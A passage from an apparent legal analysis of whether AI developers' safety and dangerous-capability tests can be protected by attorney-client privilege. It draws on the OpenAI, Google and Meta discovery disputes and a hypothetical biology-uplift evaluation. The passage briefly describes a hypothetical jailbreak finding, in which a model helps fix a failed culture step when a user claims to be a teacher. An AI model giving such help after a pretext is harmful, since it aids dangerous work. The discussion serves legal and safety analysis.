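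The grid of risks and uses would be good evidence for a privilege claim, because it ties every prompt to a legal issue. The way the findings are used is less helpful to the claim, because they guide technical repairs and further rounds of testing. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) says that red-teaming works best as a repeated exercise with the development team. DLA Piper also has an alliance with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, to combine legal and technical red-teaming "in a single engagement".

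Running a combined engagement alongside the developers is probably a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but it is close to the opposite of what Target did. Keyes protected a group that was not fixing anything and that worked apart from the people making the fixes. A plaintiff could argue that a combined engagement has an obvious business purpose because it is meant to improve the product. DLA Piper could answer by splitting the work into separate streams with separate reports, but the client would then lose some of the benefit of combining them.

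Most of the firm's clients also differ from a company testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. DLA Piper lists work on a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and a company-wide assistant. Those products must comply with consumer, health and privacy laws that a lawyer can turn into test questions.

### Which subjects fit

Eichen and colleagues think privilege is clearest when a test checks compliance with a particular law or looks for output that could create liability. They think it is harder to claim for tests of general performance, and they warn that routinely adding lawyers to work with no concrete legal side may weaken the claim. Applied to the subjects that developers test, their distinction gives roughly these results:

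| Subject | A question for the lawyer | Fit with a private track |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring or lending | Is the difference between groups unlawful discrimination? | Good |
| Copyright | Is the output too similar to a protected work? | Good |
| Privacy | Does revealing this personal information break the law? | Good |
| Illegal imagery | Is the output a crime to possess, and may the company run the test at all? | Good |
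| Biological uplift | Could the company be liable if it releases the model? | Poor |
| Cyber capability | Could the test itself break computer-crime law? | Poor, apart from that question |
| Deception | Must the company report what the model did? | Poor, apart from advice on a particular incident |

Almost any dangerous behaviour raises some legal question, so raising one can't be enough for privilege. Whether the tester needs the law to score the answer matters more. Deciding whether a paragraph infringes the copyright in a novel requires a legal standard, but a biologist can decide whether a model has corrected a failed laboratory step without knowing any law. The release committee needs her conclusion whether or not it has a lawyer.

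Even for the subjects at the top of the table, only the lawyers' separate test would have a good claim to protection. A developer also routinely checks for bias and leaks of personal data because customers dislike them, and the records of those checks are ordinary business records.

### Fixing what the lawyers find

Suppose the private testers find that the model will help a user with a failed culture step if he claims to be a teacher. Engineers have to learn of this to repair the safeguard, and they may count as people with a need to know. But each engineer who reads the transcripts, and each repair based on them, makes the testing look more like quality control. Engineers are also likely to pass the findings on to other engineers, which weakens the claim to confidentiality.

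The lawyer could instead ask the safety team to add teachers to its own protocol. The team would then find and fix the failure without seeing the private transcripts. This is probably the best solution, but the team would record the failure in an ordinary log that the plaintiffs can obtain.

Keeping the finding among the lawyers would protect it best but would be the worst choice for everyone else, because the developer would release a model with a hazard that its own lawyers knew about. If the system card said that testing had found no such hazard, the statement could be misleading under California's SB 53, and privilege would not excuse it. Someone who has seen the private results would therefore have to check the public ones.

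Running every test twice is also expensive. DLA Piper writes that testing generative AI remains costly compared with adopting it, because the same question can produce different answers and testers have to repeat their work. It has also seen small technical changes weaken safeguards they should not have affected, so it advises testing at regular milestones. A developer with two testing tracks would pay for both at each milestone. For a biological uplift study, that could mean a second group of volunteers and a second set of experts.

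Time may be the larger problem. DLA Piper reports that companies often leave legal testing until just before launch, when new problems delay the release and cost more to fix. Privileged tests that start after the ordinary ones would add to that delay. If both start together, the lawyers may be testing a version of the model that the engineers have already changed.

### Questions under oath

The plaintiffs can still ask about the facts. *Upjohn* dealt with employees who had first-hand knowledge. Eichen and colleagues go further, writing that an opponent can question employees about a model's capabilities even if those employees learned of the capabilities only from a privileged report. A company might argue that the answer would simply repeat what its lawyers told the witness, but it would have much less room to object if the witness ran the test.

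OpenAI's copyright litigation shows how much opponents can learn despite a company's privilege claims. Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted Books1 and Books2, two training datasets made from pirated books. According to the company's December 2025 objection to an order in that dispute (OpenAI, 2025), the authors had already learned when and how employees downloaded the data, who discussed deleting it and when, and the technical steps of the deletion. OpenAI had also recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over, although the authors say the copies are incomplete. Only the reasons for the deletion remained in dispute.

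A developer's testers could expect similar questions about which model they tested, on what dates, and what it did.

### Proving that the developer was careful

The dataset dispute is also relevant to what a developer can say in its own defence. A party that relies on privileged advice to make its case can lose privilege through at-issue waiver.

OpenAI used the datasets to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted them in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that the datasets were deleted "due to their non-use". When the authors asked an OpenAI lawyer about the reasons in January 2025, the company claimed privilege. At a hearing in May it said it would not block questions about non-use as a cause. In June it tried to replace the original letters with versions that left out the explanation, and by the end of July it claimed that it had no unprivileged reasons. In their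 brief, the authors counted five inconsistent positions (Class Plaintiffs, 2025).

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege. According to D'Angelo, she found it hard to believe that the reasons for the deletion were privileged at all, since privilege doesn't protect facts. Even if they were, OpenAI had disclosed one of them and kept changing its position. She also held that OpenAI had put its good faith at issue by disputing the allegation that it had wilfully infringed copyright. It had to produce its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion, and those lawyers had to testify. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes her as allowing OpenAI to keep the privilege if it gave up its good-faith defence and "any factual arguments" against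 wilfulness.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Judge Wang as finding the messages "likely probative of willfulness", and a finding of wilfulness can raise damages to $150,000 per work.

District Judge Sidney Stein set the order aside on February 6, 2026. He ruled that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying it deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them, since that statement revealed no legal advice. He called OpenAI's later claim that it had no unprivileged reasons for the deletion "inartful" and found that it had improperly instructed a witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts, but neither justified taking away the privilege. At a hearing in January, he had criticized the company's wavering as "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright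 Judge* (2026).

His third holding matters most for a developer defending its safety tests. The authors had to prove that OpenAI acted wilfully, which OpenAI had only denied. A copyright defendant who proves that it acted in good faith can have its damages cut to $200, but OpenAI was not trying to prove that and had told the court it would rely on other defences, such as fair use. Judge Stein held that it could dispute wilfulness with factual arguments and keep the privilege, as long as it did not, for example, have employees testify that they believed their activities were lawful. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* calls this a bright line between denying wrongdoing and inviting discovery into legal advice.

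By contrast, in another New York case, a pension fund's suit against Elon Musk, the judge held that defendants can't argue that they believed in good faith that their conduct was lawful while withholding what their lawyers told them about it (Spiro and Harwood, 2025, *The Implied Waiver Doctrine and the Good Faith Defense*).

Judge Stein also upheld Judge Wang's refusal to apply the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. The authors had not shown probable cause to believe that the messages were meant to further or conceal criminal infringement.

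### A negligence defence

In the hypothetical injury suit, the plaintiffs would allege negligence. The developer could deny it without disclosing any privileged files, as OpenAI did when it denied wilfulness. But OpenAI could also argue fair use, whereas a company accused of negligence usually has to show what care it took. For an AI developer, that largely means its testing and safeguards.

The developer could safely show the jury the ordinary testing track, which was never privileged. As Judge Stein noted, quoting the FirstEnergy decision, disclosing unprivileged material never waives attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs might object that the jury was seeing only the reassuring half of the testing, but in the Second Circuit that would probably not defeat the privilege. Waiver there depends on whether the defendant relies on its lawyers' advice, and relevance alone is not enough.

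If the developer relies on its private tests in court, the plaintiffs could expect to see them, along with any unfavourable tests on the same subject. For example, the developer would be relying on them if its expert told the jury that an outside law firm had also tested the model and was satisfied with the safeguards. The music publishers suing Anthropic lost protection for some of their other tests in much the same way.

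Testimony about belief, such as the head of safety saying "We thought the model was safe to release," would be harder to judge. The distinction Judge Stein drew concerned beliefs about the law, and this is a belief about a product. If she had never seen the private results, the plaintiffs would have little to argue. If she had read them, or a lawyer had summarised them for her, the plaintiffs could argue that her belief rested on privileged material and that they were entitled to test it. Courts may well disagree about this, and neither New York ruling would bind a judge applying state privilege law. The safest witness is someone the lawyers kept entirely out of the private testing, which is another reason to use separate people for it.

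### The hypothetical with two tracks

Suppose the developer had planned for this. The safety team tests the model as before and leaves behind the same protocol, transcripts, contractor's report, capability report and Slack thread. An outside law firm separately hires a second group of biologists. The lawyers list 20 situations that a plaintiff might describe to a jury, the biologists turn them into 200 prompts, and the results go only to the firm. The firm then writes a memo for the general counsel and the chief executive on what the company could owe if it releases the model.

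After people fall ill, the plaintiffs would get the documents from the ordinary track, much as Target's opponents got the first Verizon report. The developer could withhold the firm's memo. It would also have a good claim to withhold the list of situations and the lawyers' notes, because they show which lawsuits the lawyers feared, and to withhold the biologists' explanations of what particular answers meant for the legal questions.

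Privilege might not cover the 200 transcripts. A judge who followed the Workday ruling might protect them because the lawyers designed the test for legal advice. A judge who followed the contaminated-land decision would probably treat them as new data gathered by biologists and deny privilege. Federal work-product protection would probably not help, because no particular lawsuit would be in view before the release. A California state court would be more favourable, because the state protects lawyers' work more broadly and bars courts from reading documents to decide whether they are privileged.

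For a biology test, the second track protects little more. Privilege already protected the in-house lawyer's liability memo in the original version, so the second track adds a list of situations, some notes and perhaps the transcripts. The gain could be much larger for a test of whether a hiring tool discriminates, because the lawyers' comparisons make up most of that work.

The jury would see only the ordinary tests unless the developer disclosed the privileged ones. If the developer had moved its hardest questions to the lawyers to keep them from plaintiffs, it would look to the jury as though the safety team had never asked them.

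## Why might developers try anyway, and do they?

In the hypothetical, the developer's capability report is probably discoverable, and a second, privileged test would have been expensive and protected little more. The developer might still list the report on its privilege log, because a privilege claim can be worth making even if it will probably fail.

### Warnings and punitive damages

Internal warnings can help an injured person win punitive damages, which can far exceed compensation for the injury. In California, the injured person must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A report that describes a hazard, addressed to the committee that approved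 the release, could be strong evidence of both conscious disregard and management's involvement.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a boy who was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that managers knew of cheap ways to fix it. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

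The injury suits against AI developers make similar allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that the company had cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to a week, and that its systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. Seven more suits followed in California in November, alleging that OpenAI had released the model despite internal warnings. None of these cases is about weapons, but the plaintiffs need the same kind of record as the people in the hypothetical, showing what the tests found, who read the results and how long the company spent on testing.

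### The price of a weak claim

A privilege claim also delays disclosure. The District of Columbia asked a judge in August 2025 to rule that four of Meta's documents were not privileged, and Meta was still fighting over them in the District's highest court eleven months later. A plaintiff with a small law firm and medical bills to pay may settle for less during such a long dispute. Even a claim that the developer would never defend before a judge makes work for the plaintiffs, who have to notice it, question it and perhaps file a motion.

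Developers can easily make a privilege claim look plausible. An employee can copy the general counsel on an email, and a reviewer may withhold it years later because the lawyer's name is on it.

A developer also has reasons not to claim privilege or work-product protection. Publishing its tests helps it sell its models and satisfy regulators, and customers may wonder why a company that advertises its testing won't show the records to a court. In a negligence case, the developer may also want the jury to see the records as evidence of care.

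Judges can also penalize overclaiming. Under the federal rules, a party that loses a dispute over withheld documents normally pays the other side's costs unless its position was substantially justified. A judge who finds one bad claim may be suspicious of the rest of the privilege log, including the valid claim for the liability memo.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that the plaintiffs in the hypothetical are going to win, and the developer has to decide whether to claim privilege over the capability report. All the figures here are invented:

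- The developer will pay $40 million in compensation. If the jury sees the report, it will add $20 million in punitive damages.
- The claim has a 5 percent chance of success.
- Arguing about it costs the developer $300,000.
- The dispute delays payment by six months whoever wins it, and the developer earns 5 percent a year on money it has not yet paid.
- If the claim fails, there is a 20 percent chance that the judge punishes the developer in some way that costs it $5 million.

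A 5 percent chance of avoiding $20 million is worth $1 million. The developer expects to pay $59 million, so delaying payment by six months is worth about $1.5 million. Making the argument costs $300,000 and carries an expected punishment of $950,000, which is 95 percent of 20 percent of $5 million. The claim is therefore worth about $1.2 million to the developer, even though it will probably fail.

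Without the delay, the claim would lose about $250,000 instead of making a profit. California law can remove the benefit of delay. If a plaintiff in an injury case makes a formal settlement offer, the defendant rejects it, and the plaintiff then wins more than the offer at trial, the defendant owes 10 percent annual interest on the compensation. Over six months that comes to $2 million, and making the claim would leave the developer about $800,000 worse off. If the plaintiffs made no such offer, the judge would have to punish nearly half of failed claims to make this one unprofitable.

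The calculation assumes that the developer faces only one lawsuit and already knows the report is damaging. A company that expects many suits has more to lose, because opponents in later cases will quote what the judge said about it in this one. And a developer that routes a test through its lawyers must decide to do so before it sees the results. If the results are good, it can waive the privilege later, but it may then have to disclose related tests that went badly.

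### Google's "Communicate with Care"

In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022), the Justice Department, which was suing Google for monopolising internet search, accused the company of "extensive and intentional efforts to misuse the attorney-client privilege". The training programme at issue, Communicate with Care, began in 2016, according to the ABA Journal's *Google gamed attorney-client privilege, DOJ says in sanctions motion*. The government alleged that Google told employees to copy a lawyer into sensitive business emails, add a privilege label and include a generic request for advice, and that the lawyers often never replied.

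Google (2022) answered that its guidance was standard for the industry. In its presentation, Google told staff that marking a document as privileged "does not make it so," and asked them to imagine their emails in the New York Times before sending them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can teach the correct rule while its employees come to believe that adding a lawyer's name keeps an email out of court.

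Judge Amit Mehta called the labelling "eyebrow raising" but probably not something he could punish, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. He was harsher in August 2024, when he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist and wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and opponents. Above the Law (2024) quotes him as adding that it was no wonder the case had lacked the kind of openly anticompetitive messages that might otherwise have turned up. The government had asked for sanctions over both copying lawyers on emails and a policy of deleting employees' chats after 24 hours, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. Mehta imposed none, because he could find Google liable without them.

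Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in a separate case about Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable" but that she did not need to decide the question, because the government had won on the evidence it had (Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

Judge James Donato, who presided over Epic Games' suit about Google's app store, went furthest in criticizing Google. In an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), he described troubling trial evidence of improper privilege claims by Google employees, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, Pichai had admitted marking emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential. Edelman,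 a longstanding critic of Google, also quotes Donato as calling the practice a "frankly astonishing abuse".

Google was penalised in the Epic case for deleting chats. Donato told the jury it could assume the deleted chats contained evidence unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company. For the privilege labels, the three judges mostly just scolded Google. A company that cared only about the outcome of those cases might conclude that the labels were worth the risk, though the government still won without the missing messages. The example's 20 percent chance of punishment may even be too high.

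An AI developer that copied the practice would probably have less success than Google in withholding the documents themselves. Judge Wang reviewed OpenAI's messages one at a time, including those from a Slack channel set up on the general counsel's instructions, and did not treat a message as privileged just because a lawyer was silently present.

### Lawyers' advice on Meta's research

Lawyers can also influence what researchers write. In *District of Columbia v. Meta*, a suit over the effects of Meta's platforms on teenagers' mental health, Meta handed over four internal documents and then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents contained messages that Meta's researchers wrote to each other between November 2022 and July 2023 about what the company's lawyers had told them.

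Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents and described them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta was already defending a large group of federal lawsuits on the same subject.

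Williams assumed the messages were privileged and applied the crime-fraud exception. In the District, the party seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. Her court also extends the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the adversary system. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice "to obfuscate its potential liability" and ordered it to produce the documents within a week. In a footnote she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong.

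Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, accusing the company of trying to recharacterise the messages by "sleight of hand" (Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for mandamus, the exceptional remedy that KBR had won, but the court refused in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud. Its refusal therefore left Williams's order standing without settling whether she had read the exception correctly.

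Two California courts looked at the same four documents and disagreed with her. The federal magistrate judge who handles discovery in the nationwide litigation ruled in January 2026, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). The judge accepted that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose its protection. But *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. The judge left the messages privileged and ordered Meta to produce both sets of versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask again.

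Three days later a state judge in Los Angeles held that a lawyer's advice about what to research, how to characterise the research and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as the company doesn't destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the ruling in support of Meta. The Chamber, which represents business, argues that Williams's idea of obfuscating liability would cover ordinary advice. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, or to write "this is negligence" in their notes. The Chamber has a point, because nearly all advice on reducing legal risk makes some future plaintiff's case harder to prove. The California test is clearer because it depends on whether the company destroyed or concealed evidence.

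A later ruling may matter more to AI developers because it does not rely on the crime-fraud exception. In August 2026, four states were in trial against Meta before Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. They wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she refused to bar the testimony and said she would look at each communication separately. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged. She protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that his testimony was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the case was about Facebook and Instagram.

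Gonzalez Rogers gave an example that fits a capability report well. A lawyer tells a researcher to change report A, and the company issues a revised version, A1. Even if the lawyer's instruction is privileged, the researcher can testify about what A contained.

Suppose the in-house lawyer in the hypothetical had read a draft of the capability report and asked the safety team to delete the sentence about the failed laboratory step. Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, her request would probably not be privileged. Under the magistrate judge's approach, the request might stay private, but the plaintiffs would get both drafts. The deletion could hurt the developer more than the sentence would have, because a jury could compare the drafts and guess at the reason. If the developer had also overwritten the first draft after the illnesses began, even the California judges might let the plaintiffs read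 the lawyer's message.

The crime-fraud exception is also limited in time. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors over AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply it to a document written after the alleged crime was over. The plaintiffs had cited no authority for extending it that far and had not argued that the crime was still under way. For the same reason, the exception usually would not apply to a lawyers' memo assessing a past release. It would be much more likely to apply to advice on wording a system card to hide a known hazard, because the company would be using that advice to mislead people.

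### What AI developers have claimed

No AI developer is publicly known to have claimed privilege over a dangerous-capability evaluation in court. The known disputes concern Workday's bias tests, OpenAI's messages about training data and its spreadsheet of prompts for copyright compliance, and Meta's documents in the *Kadrey* case.

A lack of public examples is weak evidence that developers don't claim privilege or work-product protection for safety evaluations. Privilege logs go to the opposing party and rarely become public, and few injury suits over AI have gone far enough for a judge to rule on such a claim. Many may settle first. A developer could also keep an evaluation from outsiders for years without mentioning privilege, because nobody had sued and asked for it.

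The review of OpenAI's leadership shows how much a company can withhold when it does use lawyers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, then agreed within days to take him back. A new board committee had the law firm WilmerHale investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the underlying findings. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, complained in *The Economist* that the company had given few specifics and had not shared the report with its employees or the public.

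OpenAI would have a strong claim to privilege over WilmerHale's work. Outside lawyers investigated a specific event after it happened, as in the FirstEnergy case, where the Sixth Circuit held that publishing an investigation's conclusions doesn't waive protection for the advice behind them. A safety evaluation has none of these advantages. However, the summary included a public statement about whether safety had played a part, which outsiders cannot check.

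OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that wants the public to believe its account of an incident has to show some of the evidence.

### Would protection make testing more candid?

The best public argument for protecting evaluations is that researchers will look harder for hazards, and write about them more frankly, if they don't expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read the results to a jury. *Upjohn* rests on similar reasoning about what employees tell lawyers. Some American courts have also recognised a self-critical-analysis privilege, which protects an organisation's honest review of its own failures even if no lawyer took part. It is usually traced to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings about the patient's death. He thought doctors would not criticise one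 another's work if the criticism could end up in a malpractice suit.

An AI developer would find it hard to use the self-critical analysis privilege in the courts where it is most likely to be sued. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee from before his accident. The trial judge ruled that the minutes were privileged, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the privilege, if it existed at all, did not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. The court reasoned that companies have many reasons to conduct such reviews, above all to avoid being sued, and rarely expect them to remain confidential, so the risk of disclosure would seldom prevent them.

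State courts are no more receptive. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court refused to recognise the privilege because judges there can't create privileges the legislature has not enacted.

*Dowling*'s reasoning fits pre-release evaluations closely. A developer tests a model because it doesn't want to release a dangerous product, its framework requires it, and customers ask about the results. California's disclosure law now adds a legal reason. The argument for protection is stronger for tests that nobody requires, such as an expensive study of an unlikely hazard, because a developer could drop one without anyone noticing. But no court has drawn that distinction for AI, and a legislature could draw it more precisely, as Congress did when it protected hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations.

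Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that organisations can learn less when legal protection depends on involving lawyers. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers and people who work in security, risk and insurance about how companies respond to data breaches. Lawyers often run these investigations, partly because companies hope this will keep the findings out of court. Interviewees described lawyers who restricted contact between forensic investigators and the client's staff, discouraged recommendations for better defences and limited who could read the conclusions. The study concluded that this pursuit of confidentiality frequently undermines the long-term security of clients and of society. The interviews can't measure how many breaches the practice causes. Woods told The Stack that it is much less common in Britain, where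 lawsuits over breaches matter less, which offers some support for the explanation that lawsuits encourage it.

A developer whose lawyers controlled its capability tests would have the same problem. The study counts less against the self-critical-analysis privilege, which doesn't require a lawyer and so wouldn't give a company the same reason to keep the findings from its engineers. That privilege would mainly disadvantage injured people, who would lose evidence of what the company knew.

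### Testing less, or writing less down

Weak protection could also do harm, because a developer that can't keep its evaluations private might run fewer of them or leave the worst findings out of the written record.

Developers seem less likely to respond by skipping the tests. California's disclosure law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and a developer that ignored an obvious hazard could lose a negligence case for that reason alone. Developers have more freedom to limit what they test and how. A framework can leave a subject out, or call for a short automated test where a study with volunteers would reveal more, and a developer's lawyers might well prefer the short test. Nobody has measured whether AI developers do this.

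Writing less is easier, and companies already do it. The Chamber's brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Much of the advice is sensible, since an employee who exaggerates in an email can mislead her colleagues as well as a jury. But the habit of writing less can lead to deleting records, as it did with Google's chats, and Judge Mehta thought the habit helped explain the gaps in the government's evidence.

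Once a developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a federal judge can impose sanctions if the developer loses irreplaceable messages. Before then, the law of evidence does little to make anyone write anything down. In the hypothetical, nobody had fallen ill when the researchers discussed the scores, so they could have talked in a meeting room and left no Slack thread.

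Software records the prompts, answers and scores of an automated test even if nobody wants a record, so transcripts are the records least likely to disappear. A researcher's judgement is easier to leave out. The transcript would still show that the model had corrected the failed step, but it might take a biologist to see that the correction would get a beginner past the point where most attempts fail. If she said so only in a meeting, the plaintiffs could question her under oath a year later, but they would have to rely on her memory, as would the engineers who built the next model's safeguards.
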